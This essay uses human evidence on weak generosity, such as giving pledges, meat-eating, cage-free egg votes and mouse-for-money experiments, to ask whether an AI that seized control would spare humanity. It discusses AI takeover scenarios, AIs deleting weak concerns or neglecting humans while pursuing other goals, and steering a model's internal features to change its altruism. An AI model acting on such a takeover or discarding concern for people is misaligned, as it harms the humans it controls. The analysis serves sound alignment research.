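People often find it easier to give up money they don't have yet. Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi used this in a pension plan called Save More Tomorrow, in which employees agreed in advance to save part of each future pay rise. At the first company to try it, employees who joined the plan raised their saving from 3.5% to 13.6% of their pay over 40 months.

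*Give more tomorrow* (Breman, 2011) applied the idea to charity in two field experiments. Breman asked some monthly donors to increase their donations immediately and others to do so in one or two months. Donors agreed to larger increases on average when the increase would start later. This difference persisted in follow-up data, so donors didn't simply cancel when the higher payments began.

However, these people were already donors. In *Time-Inconsistent Charitable Giving*, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2016) asked laboratory subjects to donate $5. About 30% agreed to give it that day, and about 45% agreed when they would pay a week later. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia argue that ordinary models of weak self-control can't explain this difference, and that it depends on how people want to see themselves and appear to others. A person who agrees to give next week can enjoy feeling generous today.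 If they are right, a delay may do little for an agent that doesn't care about its image.

Automatic giving requires less of donors, who only have to avoid cancelling. In 2013, the British government's Behavioural Insights Team reported on a payroll giving scheme. About half of new donors ended up with gifts that rose by 3% a year when they had to opt out of the increase, compared with around one in ten when they had to opt in. An annual increase helps keep a monthly gift from shrinking as a share of pay.

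Giving by default may also become a habit. Heger's *Altruism begets altruism* describes an experiment in which a default option led some people to give in the first round who otherwise wouldn't have. That made them 40 percentage points more likely to give in the second round, which tripled the rate. But defaults can also lead people to give less. Steffen Altmann and colleagues varied the amount that a donation website filled in. More people gave exactly that amount, but total donations didn't change, because some gave less than they otherwise would have.

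### How long pledges last

Some of the best records of a long commitment come from Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge to give at least 10% of their income to highly effective charities for life. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, fitted a curve to ten years of members' records. The percentage who record any donation *t* years after their first year is roughly

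P(t) = 28 + 31 × 0.52^t

This gives 59% in the first year, 44% in the second, 36% in the third and 29% after five years, before levelling off at 28%. Members who pledged between 2020 and 2023 and kept recording their donations gave a steady average of about $8,500 a year.

A member who gave $8,500 a year for the 35 years until retirement would give about $300,000. Whitfield estimates that the average member will give about $100,000, mostly because so many stop giving.

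Members don't have to record their donations, so some of those who seem to have stopped may still be giving. When Giving What We Can surveyed members who had recorded nothing in 2023, only about 10% replied, but 28 of the 48 who answered said they had donated to highly effective charities. The researchers then followed up with 50 of those who hadn't replied. The six who gave a figure all said zero, and two others said they had donated but were vague about the details. If the six are typical of those who didn't reply to the first survey, only about 40% of all members gave to highly effective charities that year. Most of those who answered the follow-up said they meant to give in future or had too little income, and some may have given to charities that don't count towards the pledge.

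Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, which used newer data, found that members drop out even faster than this, but that those who stay give more over time. People who made a temporary trial pledge before the lifelong one were much more likely to stay. Practice may have made the pledge easier to keep, or the trial may have deterred people from making a lifelong pledge they would have abandoned.

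These figures also overstate how much a pledge adds. Whitfield estimates from members' own guesses about what they would otherwise have done that only about a third of their donations happened because of Giving What We Can. Many people who take the pledge were already generous. A tenth of one's income is also a large commitment for a weak motive. A 1% pledge might last longer because it is so small, or people might forget it sooner.

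Other evidence comes from effective altruism, the movement that Giving What We Can belongs to, whose members try to use reason and evidence to do the most good. In *Empirical data on value drift*, Joey Savoie (2018) looked back at 38 people he had met in his first year in the movement. He put a rough percentage on each person's dedication, based on how important altruism was in their life and not just on donations. After about five years, nine of the 16 people at around 50% were still at that level, compared with eight of the 22 at around 10%. A larger share of the more dedicated group had kept their level, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance.

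Savoie included only people he had stayed in touch with well enough to know what they were doing. He suspected that this made drift look rarer than it was, because he tended to lose contact with people who left. A commenter checked the 17 people who had founded the Centre for Effective Altruism and judged that about three-quarters were still highly dedicated six and a half years later. Founders are hardly typical members, although another commenter noted that they were all students and volunteers at the time.

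Some people who appear to drift still have the same values. One commenter on Savoie's post, who had recently had a baby, found that others in the movement kept assuming she no longer cared about having an impact. She argued that people may care as much as before but find it harder to act. In the terms used here, their weight on helping stays the same while its share falls. Savoie thought that moving cities, starting work and having children caused many of the changes he saw, and he recommended automatic donations and funds that can only pay out to charity.

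For *Value Drift in the Effective Altruism Movement*, Jurczyk (2019) interviewed 18 members of the movement, most of whom reported no significant drift. Those who did report it often blamed losing touch with the community, competing values or burnout. Jurczyk acknowledges that the volunteers were more involved than the average member, so they had probably drifted less.

### What keeps people to a rule

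Among Giving What We Can's members who still record donations, the average amount given holds steady or rises over the years, while many other members stop recording altogether. If giving depended only on how much people cared, and their concern faded slowly, we would expect members to give a little less each year. The actual pattern could arise because members treat the pledge as a rule, which they either keep or abandon. It could also arise because some members keep giving but get bored with recording it, although the follow-up survey suggests that this isn't the main explanation.

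A person's stable share may therefore reflect her rule more than the weight she puts on helping. The founder in the table gives exactly 2% as long as she keeps her rule, whether she values a stranger's dollar at 30 cents or 20. If she abandons the rule, her share drops to zero at once, even if she cares as much as before.

People who give a constant percentage may only be following a convention, which weakens the comparison with Greenblatt's relative caring, where the share stays constant however rich the AI becomes. Their rules also often have outside support, such as a yearly meeting with a bishop, a community of friends or an employer's payroll system. An AI could adopt a similar rule, but after a takeover it might have no such support and might revise the rule.

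The rule's schedule matters too. The Giving Pledge sets no yearly rate, so its signers can put off giving, while someone whose rule is to give 2% every January will notice within a year if she has stopped.

### What the rule leaves out

The founder's 2% rule covers only that share of her money and doesn't affect how she runs her company. Suppose she cuts her cleaners' hours to save money, and some of them end up at the food bank she supports. She may never connect the two, because she thinks about the food bank in December and about the cleaners' hours when she goes through the budget.

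The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre regarded this kind of separation as a threat to morality. In *Social Structures and their Threats to Moral Agency* (1999), he recalls a study of the American electric power industry in the 1970s in which he had played a small part. Executives answered much the same questions differently depending on whether they were thinking as executives, parents or citizens, and they seemed unaware of it. They could seriously consider reducing the total amount of power people used when they thought as consumers or citizens, but not when they thought as executives.

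MacIntyre's most extreme case is an imagined railway official called J. Early in his career, J is mildly curious about what his trains carry, but his superiors tell him to attend only to his own job, and he gets into the habit of not asking. Later the trains carry Jews to extermination camps, and J says sincerely that he didn't know and that it wasn't his place to know. He may have been a kind father throughout. MacIntyre doesn't excuse him, because he thinks people have to work at not noticing contradictions between their roles and are therefore partly responsible for keeping those roles separate. He contrasts them with people who have *integrity*, who keep the same moral character in every role.

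The power study is limited evidence for a claim about modern life, and MacIntyre calls its findings a mild example. In a doctoral thesis that develops MacIntyre's ideas, Sinnicks argues that MacIntyre overstates how much people accept the dominant definitions of success. If Sinnicks is right, more people may bring their private values to work than MacIntyre feared.

The psychologist Albert Bandura studied what he called *moral disengagement*, in which people do harm without feeling that they have betrayed their values. They may tell themselves that the harm serves a good cause, use a milder word for it, hold their superiors responsible, avoid looking at the results, or think of the victims as less than human. This lets them keep their values without applying them to what they are doing.

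In a 2005 study, Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo questioned staff at prisons in three southern American states that carried out executions. Members of the execution teams were the most likely to justify the death penalty, deny personal responsibility and dehumanize the condemned. Staff who comforted prisoners and the families of victims rejected such reasoning even more strongly than guards who had no part in executions. The study can't show whether the job changed people's thinking or people with different views ended up in different jobs. But it fits MacIntyre's suspicion that a person's role partly determines how much her concern for others affects her conduct.

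How an AI uses the rest of its resources can affect people more than the budget it reserves for them. An AI might reliably reserve a billionth of its resources for human welfare and still boil the oceans, because it never considered humans when it planned its factories. To prevent that, concern for humans would have to limit how the AI pursued its main goal. People do have rules of that kind, such as never lying to investors, but a person can keep a giving pledge for forty years without having such a rule.

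## How people treat animals they care about a little

The founder might brake for a hedgehog on her way home to a chicken dinner. She likes animals in general, but braking takes only a second, while sparing the chicken would mean giving up something she wants. The treatment of animals is the human evidence closest to the question about AI, because animals can't bargain or take revenge and most of the people around them wish them well.

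Christiano thought people would kill a cow only for something that mattered to them. Soares expected people's other desires to change how they helped a weaker species. Both could be right, because people might spare an animal without giving it a good life, or give it a good life that isn't the one it would want.

Farmers raise and slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year, so the species is in no danger of extinction, but most chickens live in crowded sheds. A neutered indoor cat usually lives well, though it might have chosen a different life. A wild deer goes where it likes but may starve in winter.

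### Liking animals and eating them

Most people who eat meat also like animals and dislike harming them, which psychologists call the *meat paradox*. Few give up meat to resolve it. Meat-eaters feel less warmly towards farm animals than other people do, but their attitudes are still positive on average, according to *Meat-eating justifications in Türkiye*.

People can also ease the conflict by thinking less of the animal. In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian, 2010), participants ate either dried beef or dried nuts and then answered questions about a cow. Those who ate beef rated the cow's moral status lower and felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general.

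Expecting to eat meat can have a similar effect. In *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues asked 120 Australian students to rate the mental capacities of a cow or a sheep, such as whether it could feel fear or make plans. The students later wrote an essay about how meat reaches the supermarket, with a plate of roast meat and a bowl of apples in front of them, and then rated the other species. The average rating fell from 4.31 to 4.03 on a seven-point scale among students who expected to taste that animal's meat, but hardly changed among those who expected an apple (4.40 and 4.38). Students whose ratings fell more also tended to feel slightly less bad.

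In *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated two other, simpler studies from the original paper, with 959 American meat-eaters. Participants gave an average rating of 4.81 to an animal that would spend its days grazing and 4.66 to one on its way to slaughter. They always rated the grazing animal first, so rating a second animal may explain some of the drop. But the students in the earlier study who expected apples also rated two animals, and their ratings stayed the same, so order probably isn't the whole explanation.

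The fall was only 0.15 points, so people who had just read that a lamb would be killed, butchered and sent to supermarkets still thought it had nearly as much of a mind as a lamb in a field. Jacobs and colleagues also found that participants who thought animals in general had richer minds were barely less willing to eat them (a correlation of −0.06). People do adjust their beliefs about animals to fit their wish to eat them, but that can't explain most meat-eating.

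Bastian and colleagues accept that many people feel no conflict when they eat a steak. They suggest that people get used to eating meat over a lifetime, until only a reminder of the animal's suffering brings the conflict back. If so, concern for animals usually has no effect because it never comes to mind at dinner, much as some of Darley and Batson's students didn't notice that a man might need help. An AI could similarly neglect humans without concluding that they didn't matter.

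### Votes for hens and purchases of eggs

In 2008, 63% of California's voters backed a ban on small cages for laying hens. At the time, 90 to 95% of the eggs Californians bought came from such cages, according to the agricultural economist Jayson Lusk in *Why don't people vote like they shop?* Ten years later, about 62% voted for Proposition 12, which banned all sales of eggs from caged hens, though only 15% of the eggs sold that year were cage-free, according to Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025) in *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*.

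Cage-free eggs cost $1.37 more per dozen on average. Californians eat about 300 eggs a year each, roughly what one hen lays, so a person could have kept one hen out of a cage for about $34 a year. Most shoppers didn't pay the extra money, although most voters were willing to make everyone pay it.

The voters and the shoppers could be different people, so Lusk and three colleagues, including Bailey Norwood and Glynn Tonsor, had the same people shop and vote. Participants chose between a cheaper cookie made with eggs from caged hens, a more expensive one made with cage-free eggs, a snack without animal products, and nothing. They then voted on whether to ban the cheaper cookie for their group. *Why don't we vote like we shop?* reports that about 80% of those who had chosen the cheaper cookie voted to ban it. When a ban passed, 22% to 43% of those who had bought a cookie stopped buying one,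 depending on the version of the experiment.

Some participants may not have realised what they were buying, but even with clear labels, there was still a gap of 15 to 20 percentage points between the share of votes for a ban and the share of purchases that were cage-free.

Vukina and colleagues explain the gap with a simple model. Suppose a shopper would pay one cent to keep hens out of cages for as long as it takes them to lay a dozen eggs. She buys the caged eggs, because a cent is less than $1.37. But a ban would also cover the eggs that everyone else buys. If *λ* (lambda) is what she would pay per dozen and *N* is the number of other people buying caged eggs, she buys cage-free eggs when

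λ > $1.37

but supports a ban when

λ(1 + N) > $1.37

If the ban covers a thousand other buyers, it is worth about $10 to her and adds only $1.37 to what she pays for her own eggs. If it covers 30 million, she would support it even if she valued each dozen at five millionths of a cent, so a very weak concern can decide a vote.

An AI in sole control would resemble a voter in that its decision would cover everyone, but it would have to supply all the resources itself. If helping each person takes more than the AI thinks that person's welfare is worth, helping eight billion people multiplies the loss by eight billion. What people buy is therefore a better guide than how they vote to the behavior of an AI whose concern adds up across people in this way, and it is also the less encouraging of the two.

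The model may not explain the gap, though. It predicts a wider gap in larger groups, but Lusk's team found a wider gap in groups of about five than in groups of about fifty. Vukina and colleagues found wider gaps where the premium for cage-free eggs was higher, as their model predicts, but they couldn't test the effect of group size because they had only one statewide vote.

People may also buy caged eggs because nobody in particular is responsible for the hens. The Becker Friedman Institute describes an experiment in which people could help the poor members of their group by giving individually or by voting for the whole group to give. They voted to give more readily than they gave individually when each had to split the gift among all the poor members or give it to one at random. When each had a particular partner to help, they gave about as readily as they voted. This explanation is more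 encouraging, because an AI in sole control would have nobody else to leave the job to.

Lusk's *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money* describes a survey of more than 3,500 people by Norwood, Tonsor and Lusk. Close to 20% said they would vote for laws to address a social issue but wouldn't donate to it, while most preferred combining public and private action. These answers were hypothetical, and the gap between voting and spending was much bigger in actual egg sales.

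The ban helped hens more than years of shoppers' individual choices did. A ban works like the rules that protect small commitments, because people decide once instead of weighing $1.37 against a hen's welfare every week.

### Ten euros or a mouse

Egg buyers seldom think about a particular hen. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech made the harm to an animal much harder to ignore. Participants in Bonn watched a video of mice dying slowly from poison gas, then chose between €10 and the life of a mouse. About 46% took the money. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, and the researchers bought and looked after those that participants saved.

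Other participants bargained in pairs over a mouse's life. If a buyer and a seller agreed on how to split €20, they got the money and the mouse died. In ten rounds, 72% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. When nine sellers competed for seven buyers, 76% of people were willing to trade and the average price of a mouse's life fell to €5.10, according to The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013). Falk concluded that people in markets break their own moral standards.

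Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, objected that the researchers should have compared how many mice died. By that measure the pairs were hardly worse, with 47.7% of mice dying against 45.9% for people choosing alone. Breyer and Weimann also pointed out that someone choosing alone made one decision, whereas the pairs made ten and the researchers paid out only one of them.

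Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of bargaining from that of repetition. They replaced the mouse with a donation of 60 Swiss francs for surgery on a leprosy patient in India. Participants could receive up to 20 francs in return for preventing the donation. The table shows the percentage willing to prevent it for 10 francs or less.

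| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing alone | 41% | 69% |
| Bargaining in a pair | 42% | 75% |

Bargaining made almost no difference, but repetition did, partly because both teams classified participants by the lowest price they accepted in any round. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price instead, the figure for ten rounds was about 57% in both conditions.

Of the 98 participants who chose alone ten times, 57 changed their price between rounds. Among these, 51 accepted 10 francs or less at least once, but only 24 did so every time. If the harm is irreversible, one bad round is enough, which resembles the problem a commenter on Redwood Research's notes saw in long plans. However, participants may have been less careful because each round had only a one in ten chance of counting.

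We can learn less from the experiments about the effects of competition, which would matter if several AIs were rivals. *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) compared 45 experimental designs and found that results varied between them by much more than chance would explain. A single design with mice or leprosy patients is therefore weak evidence either way.

The choices people made alone give Christiano some support. Just over half of Falk and Szech's participants gave up €10 to save one mouse. A billionth of €1.5 million in lifetime earnings is about 0.15 cents, so these participants gave up more than six thousand times that amount. When the researchers offered a range of prices, 27% refused even €50 to let a mouse die, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *Markets Tempt*. Few people would probably accept a tenth of a cent, though the researchers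 didn't test this.

Most of these students presumably ate meat that week. They could care enough about a mouse to give up €10 when someone showed them how it would die, and still give very little weight to animals they didn't see. The price a person puts on an animal's life therefore seems to depend heavily on how the choice is presented, which makes it difficult to infer a single weight from her behaviour and apply it to an AI.

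### What conservation spending has bought

In 2023, the world spent about $220 billion on nature-based solutions, which include protecting and restoring ecosystems, according to UNEP's *State of finance for nature 2026*. That was roughly 0.2% of world output, which was about $106 trillion. Another $7.3 trillion, or about 7% of output, went to activities that harm nature. Of that, $4.9 trillion came from private companies and investors, and the rest was public subsidies for things such as fossil fuels and farming, according to Eco-Business' *Harmful investments outpace nature protection by 30 to 1*.

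Even the 0.2% overstates how much people give up for animals, because some of it pays for forests and wetlands that protect towns from floods. The private sector supplied only $23 billion, about 0.02% of world output, according to IISD's *UNEP report calls for increase in NbS investment to meet global goals*.

Donations are also small. American charities for animals and the environment together receive around 3% of all donations, according to Giving USA. Since Americans give away about 2% of GDP, that is roughly 0.06% of GDP. Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses such charities, has estimated that only about 1% of American donations to animal charities go to groups that specialise in farmed animals, while most go to shelters for cats and dogs. Farmed animals receive this small share even though they far outnumber pets.

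These small shares have saved some species. In 1987, when only 27 California condors were left, biologists caught the last wild ones to breed them in captivity. There are now more than 500, many of them in the wild. The birds almost certainly wouldn't have chosen capture, but without it the species would probably be extinct. Their captivity was somewhat like the shelters in Greenblatt's scenario, except that the keepers wanted to release the condors.

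Humpback whales recovered with less interference. In the western South Atlantic, hunting had reduced them from about 27,000 to 450 by the 1950s. In 2019, Alexandre Zerbini and colleagues estimated that the population had returned to about 25,000. The recovery mostly required whalers to stop killing them, which was easier once people had cheaper substitutes for whale oil. Leaving a wild animal alone also lets it live more or less as it wants, without anyone having to work out what it wants.

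People have been much less generous where animals need land that could grow crops or feed cattle. UNEP says that the wildlife populations scientists monitor have declined by an average of 73% since 1970. That doesn't mean that 73% of wild animals have disappeared, but the decline is severe. It happened while people were spending far more than a billionth of their resources on nature. Very little of the $7.3 trillion was spent because anyone wanted to destroy nature. Most of it built or supported farms, roads and power stations, which harmed animals as a side effect.

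This supports the worry that setting aside some resources for helping doesn't restrain what an agent does with the rest. But it weakens Greenblatt's estimate less than it seems to, because people and wild animals compete for the same planet. Protecting every habitat would require people to give up much of their food and income. An AI that could expand into space might need to give up far less to leave humans the Earth. The human record shows what happens to weak concern when the sacrifice is substantial, but people have rarely been able to save everything by giving up a billionth of what they had.

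### Help that the recipient would choose

Researchers can find out some of what animals want. Hens about to lay, for example, will push open heavy doors to reach a nest box. Traditional battery cages don't have nest boxes, but cage-free barns can. Farmers usually kill cage-free hens too when they begin to lay fewer eggs, and few supporters of Proposition 12 were asking for that to change. The law improved the hens' lives within limits set by people's wish to keep eating eggs.

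Affection can also harm animals. Breeders have given pugs and French bulldogs such flat faces that many struggle to breathe, largely because buyers find the look endearing. Many of these buyers adore their dogs and spend a lot on vets. Soares feared something similar from an AI that kept humans around and edited them to suit its tastes.

People can say what they want, so we can test more directly than with animals whether helpers respect it. Economists distinguish *pure altruists*, who want others to be better off by their own standards, from *paternalistic altruists*, who want others to have particular things. If a woman would rather keep $100 than pay it for a safer road, a pure altruist doesn't want to make her pay, but a paternalistic one may. *The Value of Private Risk Versus the Value of Public Risk* (Messer, Poe and Schulze, 2008) discusses a 1996 paper by Magnus Johannesson and colleagues,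 who used a survey with hypothetical payments to argue that people are pure altruists about safety that everyone has to fund through taxes.

In *Is Altruism Paternalistic?* (2007), Jacobsson, Johannesson and Borgquist let people make real donations to smokers with diabetes. Participants gave more when they could only give nicotine patches than when they could only give money, and when they could give either, they mostly gave patches. The smokers could have used the money to buy patches if they had wanted them. The donors evidently cared more about the smokers' health than about their wishes, though the smokers might have been grateful later.

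Sandro Ambuehl, Douglas Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels found something similar in *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021). Their participants decided which options another person could choose from, some paying a smaller sum sooner and others a larger sum later. Many removed the options that paid sooner, although they could have offered advice instead, and they believed they were helping the other person. They seemed to steer others towards choices they aspired to make themselves.

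Christiano is probably right that people change course when the creature they are helping plainly hates what they are doing. But the other person in this experiment had no way to object when an option was removed from the list, and a pug doesn't know that it could have had a longer nose. Humans would have a large advantage over hens because they could tell an AI what they wanted. This would protect them only if the AI cared about their wishes as well as their welfare, and people who care a little about others often care more about their welfare than their wishes.

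## Which human findings could hold for an AI

Almost everything known about weak motives comes from humans rather than AIs. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who set out shard theory, argued in 2022 that humans are still the best available evidence on how minds form values. Turner gave the example of researchers who had started from abstract mathematical models of an agent and tried to work out how to build an AI that wanted to make diamonds. He pointed out that some people already care about diamonds, so some real process must have led them to care. Researchers can study that process, whereas nobody knows whether the abstract designs would work.

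He wanted to find the mechanism that makes people and dogs kind, because a mechanism may carry over to an AI where a surface pattern doesn't. He wasn't arguing that an AI will be kind because they are. Cargo planes rely on the same aerodynamic principles as birds, though no bird can lift a ton. Most research on giving doesn't identify this mechanism, because a tax return shows how much someone gave but not how she came to care.

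One critic replied that humans learned to get along with others about as powerful as themselves, and that humans treat animals much worse. A healthy, strong person has a selfish reason to support rules that protect the weak, because she may fall ill and need them. Those rules can then come to protect people who were never strong. An AI that expected to stay powerful would not have this selfish reason. Others answered that parents love children they could easily overpower, and that some people become vegans for the sake of animals. Kindness evidently doesn't require equal power at the time, though these parents and vegans all grew up among equals.

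A commenter on Redwood Research's notes objected that inferring an AI's values from humans is generalizing from one example. The world's eight billion people share a brain design and an evolutionary history, so they are closer to one observation than to eight billion. One observation can still be informative. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that kindness arises in half of all minds or in one in a hundred. Finding it in the first species she examines should move her to odds of 50 to 1 that it arises in half. But this works only if humans and AIs are like random samples from the same population of minds, which the critics deny.

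### Causes of sharing that an AI might lack

The founder may be generous partly because she is running out of good ways to spend money on herself. She has one body and about sixteen waking hours a day. An AI could copy itself and run the copies on new hardware, so those limits wouldn't apply to it. If it wants as much computation as possible, a billionth galaxy would be as useful to it as the first. But developers often reward models for completing tasks, such as fixing a bug, and a fixed bug needs no further resources. Training might therefore produce some goals with diminishing returns and others without, and the human desire for money is a poor guide to how common each kind would be.

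Social pressure is one reason people give, and an AI in sole control wouldn't face it. Perhaps a third to three-quarters of people's small gifts don't depend on observers, but the figure for an AI could be anything from none to all. Developers or their software grade a model's behaviour throughout this kind of training, so the model may learn to be kind or only to satisfy the grader. Children also learn to share while adults are watching, and many still share when they grow up, but it isn't clear that the same happens in a model.

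Limited attention is the human weakness that would be easiest for an AI to overcome. If an AI did as much thinking as a trillion people, devoting a billionth of it to human welfare would be like having a thousand people work on it full time. The AI would still have to direct its thinking there. But if it cares about human welfare at all and understands its own preferences, it would be surprising if it forgot to.

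Rules might work better for an AI than for people. Members of Giving What We Can are free to stop giving at any time, whereas an AI might be able to build a commitment into its own code and into every successor it designs. But it would first need a reason to do so, and it might lack the outside support that helps people keep to their rules.

Upbringing is the hardest cause to compare. Genes can't specify who a person's relatives will be, yet most people come to love their own families. Crude inborn rewards, combined with experience, can evidently produce specific values, and shard theorists hope that crude training rewards can do something similar. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares doubted this. He thought people may feel others' pain because they model other minds with the same machinery they use for their own. An AI built differently might represent human pain accurately without having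 anything that works like pain itself. It might also find other ways to do what kindness did for our ancestors, such as earning a reputation for honesty.

*If Anyone Builds It* suggests that humans pick up many minor values from their surroundings because of peer pressure and a tribal past, and doubts that an AI would do the same. A language model does absorb its surroundings in one sense, because it learns by imitating what people write. But the human evidence can't show how often this imitation would lead a model to want what kind people want.

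### Whether caring in proportion is a mistake

Greenblatt expects an AI that cares slightly to give up the same small fraction of its resources no matter how rich it becomes. One commenter called it absurd to expect this of a superintelligence and compared the behavior to human *scope insensitivity*, the tendency to respond to a problem without much regard to its size.

The best-known example is *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992), a survey that asked shoppers at two malls how much they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil in which migrating waterfowl were dying. Some shoppers read that the covers would prevent 2,000 deaths, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The three groups offered an average of $80, $78 and $88 respectively, and the median was $25 in each. Saving a hundred times as many birds raised the average offer by only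 10%, and even that difference could easily be due to chance.

Nobody in the survey had to pay. Desvousges and colleagues left out 29% of the answers, mostly because they weren't numbers or because the shopper was rejecting the question. Exxon funded the work after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, when it expected claims based on surveys like this one. The researchers say the company didn't influence what they studied, but it had an obvious interest in the result.

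The shoppers may have been judging the deaths as a proportion of all the birds. The economist Michael Hanemann pointed out in 1994 that the questionnaires also gave this proportion, which was under 1% in the two smaller versions and about 2% in the largest. Shoppers who thought this way would have seen three rather similar problems. In 1997 Richard Carson reviewed other surveys of this kind and found that people in most of them would pay more for a larger benefit. The bird survey is therefore an extreme case, and it doesn't establish that people ignore numbers altogether.

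It also concerns a different quantity from the one in Greenblatt's prediction. The shoppers were insensitive to how many birds they would help. Greenblatt's AI is relaxed about how much it gives up. Insensitivity of the first kind would be terrible for humans. Suppose an AI's concern grew with the number of people as slowly as the shoppers' offers grew with the number of birds. If the value of saving *n* lives is proportional to *n* raised to a power *k*, the averages of $80 and $88 give

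k = ln(88/80)/ln(100) ≈ 0.02

Saving eight billion people would then be worth only about 1.6 times as much to the AI as saving one. If saving everyone took even twice as many resources as saving one, the AI might well save only one person.

Being relaxed about how much it gives up is easier to defend as a preference. Suppose an AI's utility is the logarithm of its resources *W*, plus a small bonus *v* if humans survive:

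U = ln W + v

It will give up a fraction *f* of its resources to save humans whenever *v* is greater than −ln(1 − *f*), which is almost exactly *f* when *f* is small. An AI with a *v* of two billionths will therefore give up a billionth of its resources, however large they are. Its choices are consistent with each other, so it has no error to correct as it gets smarter.

The commenter thought that caring in this way would badly damage a mind's other abilities. It would if the AI misjudged quantities, but an AI with this utility can count galaxies accurately and just cares less about each additional one. It would also be more cautious than an AI that values every galaxy equally. It would refuse an even chance of doubling its resources or losing three-quarters of them, while the other AI would accept because the gamble raises its resources by 12.5% on average. Caution might even be an advantage,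 since an AI that kept staking everything on this gamble would almost certainly end up with next to nothing.

None of this makes such a preference likely. Some human generosity seems to depend on how people describe a choice to themselves, as when contestants on *Golden Balls* treated hundreds of pounds as a trivial amount. If people spare strangers only because a loss looks small compared with something else, a clearer thinker could well stop sparing them.

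Another commenter on Redwood Research's notes tried to make the loss look large by assuming that each person needs eight tonnes of matter to live comfortably, and estimating that the same matter could do as much computing in one second as all of today's computers in about three billion years. A reader replied that this would be an equally good argument for humans to replace themselves with computers, and found that conclusion uncomfortable but not obviously wrong. Most people would presumably reject that conclusion however large the estimate was. They may be misjudging the scale, or they may not want as much computation as possible, and surveys like the one about birds can't show which.

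### Reflection, rivals and spite

An AI might be able to inspect its own values and remove the minor ones. Suppose a pill would end the founder's concern for strangers and save her $2,000 a year. If she gives because she cares, she would rather strangers have the money, so the pill would make things worse by her present values. If she gives because she hates refusing her colleague, she might take it gladly. An AI that judged changes by its current values would keep a concern it really had and delete one that only hindered its other goals. Humans usually can't delete their motives, so a person can give for decades out of a motive she would gladly lose.

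*Niceness is unnatural* gives a reason to doubt that an AI would keep even a sincere concern. Soares imagined an AI that was nice only when a smiling person was in front of its camera. Once it noticed the inconsistency, it could extend its niceness to people it couldn't see, or drop niceness altogether. Slight differences in how it resolved its internal conflicts could determine which it did. He also described a person who loves sneering at opponents but faintly doubts that they should, and who stops after thinking it over. This example is more hopeful than he intended, because the weaker motive wins. How strong a motive is before reflection may not predict whether it survives.

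Competition with rivals could remove an AI's weak motives more reliably than its own reflection would. *The Selfish Machine* describes an argument by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, that competition between companies and between militaries already subjects AI systems to a form of natural selection. He expects this to make them selfish and hungry for dominance. Whether it would also eliminate slight kindness depends on how much kindness slows an AI's growth. Suppose two AIs each double their industry every month, and one sets aside a billionth of its resources for humans at each doubling. After a hundred doublings, it is behind by about one part in ten million, which would hardly matter. But if it stops growing for a month to move people into shelters, it will be half the size of its rival.

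An AI with long-term plans could grow as ruthlessly as its rivals and be kind after it had won. Its kindness would survive, but it would come too late to save humans if the race had already boiled the oceans. The AIs could also agree to slow down together, as Greenblatt acknowledges. Human experiments on competition are little help here, because their results vary widely and no participant risked being permanently overtaken.

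Anything that lets weak kindness influence an AI would also let weak harmful motives influence it. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes asked why an AI that acts on small motives wouldn't also act on a wish to make Earth more beautiful or its economy bigger, even if that killed everyone. If Anyone Builds It says that an AI that picked up values indiscriminately from human writing would care about Hell as much as Heaven. Powerful people don't have only charitable urges either, since some enjoy having others at their mercy.

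Kind and harmful motives won't necessarily cancel out. If an AI slightly wants humans to live and has an even weaker wish for them to die, it will act on the stronger wish. But an AI that slightly wants humans alive and slightly wants them humiliated can easily have both. Greenblatt thinks an active wish to kill people is unlikely, and estimated that it adds about an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction.

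Even harmless motives could be a problem if there were enough of them. An AI with a million weak concerns could give each one a billionth of its resources and use only a thousandth in total. With a trillion concerns, giving each the same share would take a thousand times the resources it had. Humans would then have to compete with its other minor interests as well as its main goal.

### What language models do in these experiments

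Researchers have started running the same experiments on language models. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight models play the dictator game. All eight were well behind the best models of late 2026. The researchers worded the question ten ways and asked each version ten times. Most of the models typically split the money equally, whereas people give away about 28% on average. When the models didn't split it equally, they usually gave more than half. One model, from the Chinese developer Qwen, was more often selfish.

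The results also depended on details that shouldn't matter. Google's Gemini gave away much more when the question used "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". It became more generous as the sum increased, while people tend to give a smaller share of larger sums. Several models gave more when the researchers put a commercial chatbot's lengthy standing instructions before the question. Einwiller and colleagues suggest that the models may treat fairness as a safe answer, or may have no self-interest that competes with it.

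Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, studied a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. It gave away 46% of the money on average when the instructions described no character. Telling it to act as a selfish decision-maker lowered this to 22%, and telling it to act as a generous one raised it to 49%. The researchers compared the model's internal activity under the two descriptions and picked out the 2,048 features, or patterns of activity, that differed most, about one in every 4,000 they could measure.

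They then changed some of those features directly, without changing the instructions, and the model's giving changed too. The same intervention worked in a game where the model decides how much money to entrust to another player. Pushing the model's activity in the generous direction raised the average amount entrusted from 16% to 43% of its money, and pushing it the other way lowered the average to 3%. The intervention barely changed the model's answers to three reasoning puzzles. The model therefore has something more general than a memorised habit of splitting money equally. This is the kind of mechanism Turner wanted researchers to find, but somebody with access to a model could also easily use it to turn the model's generosity down.

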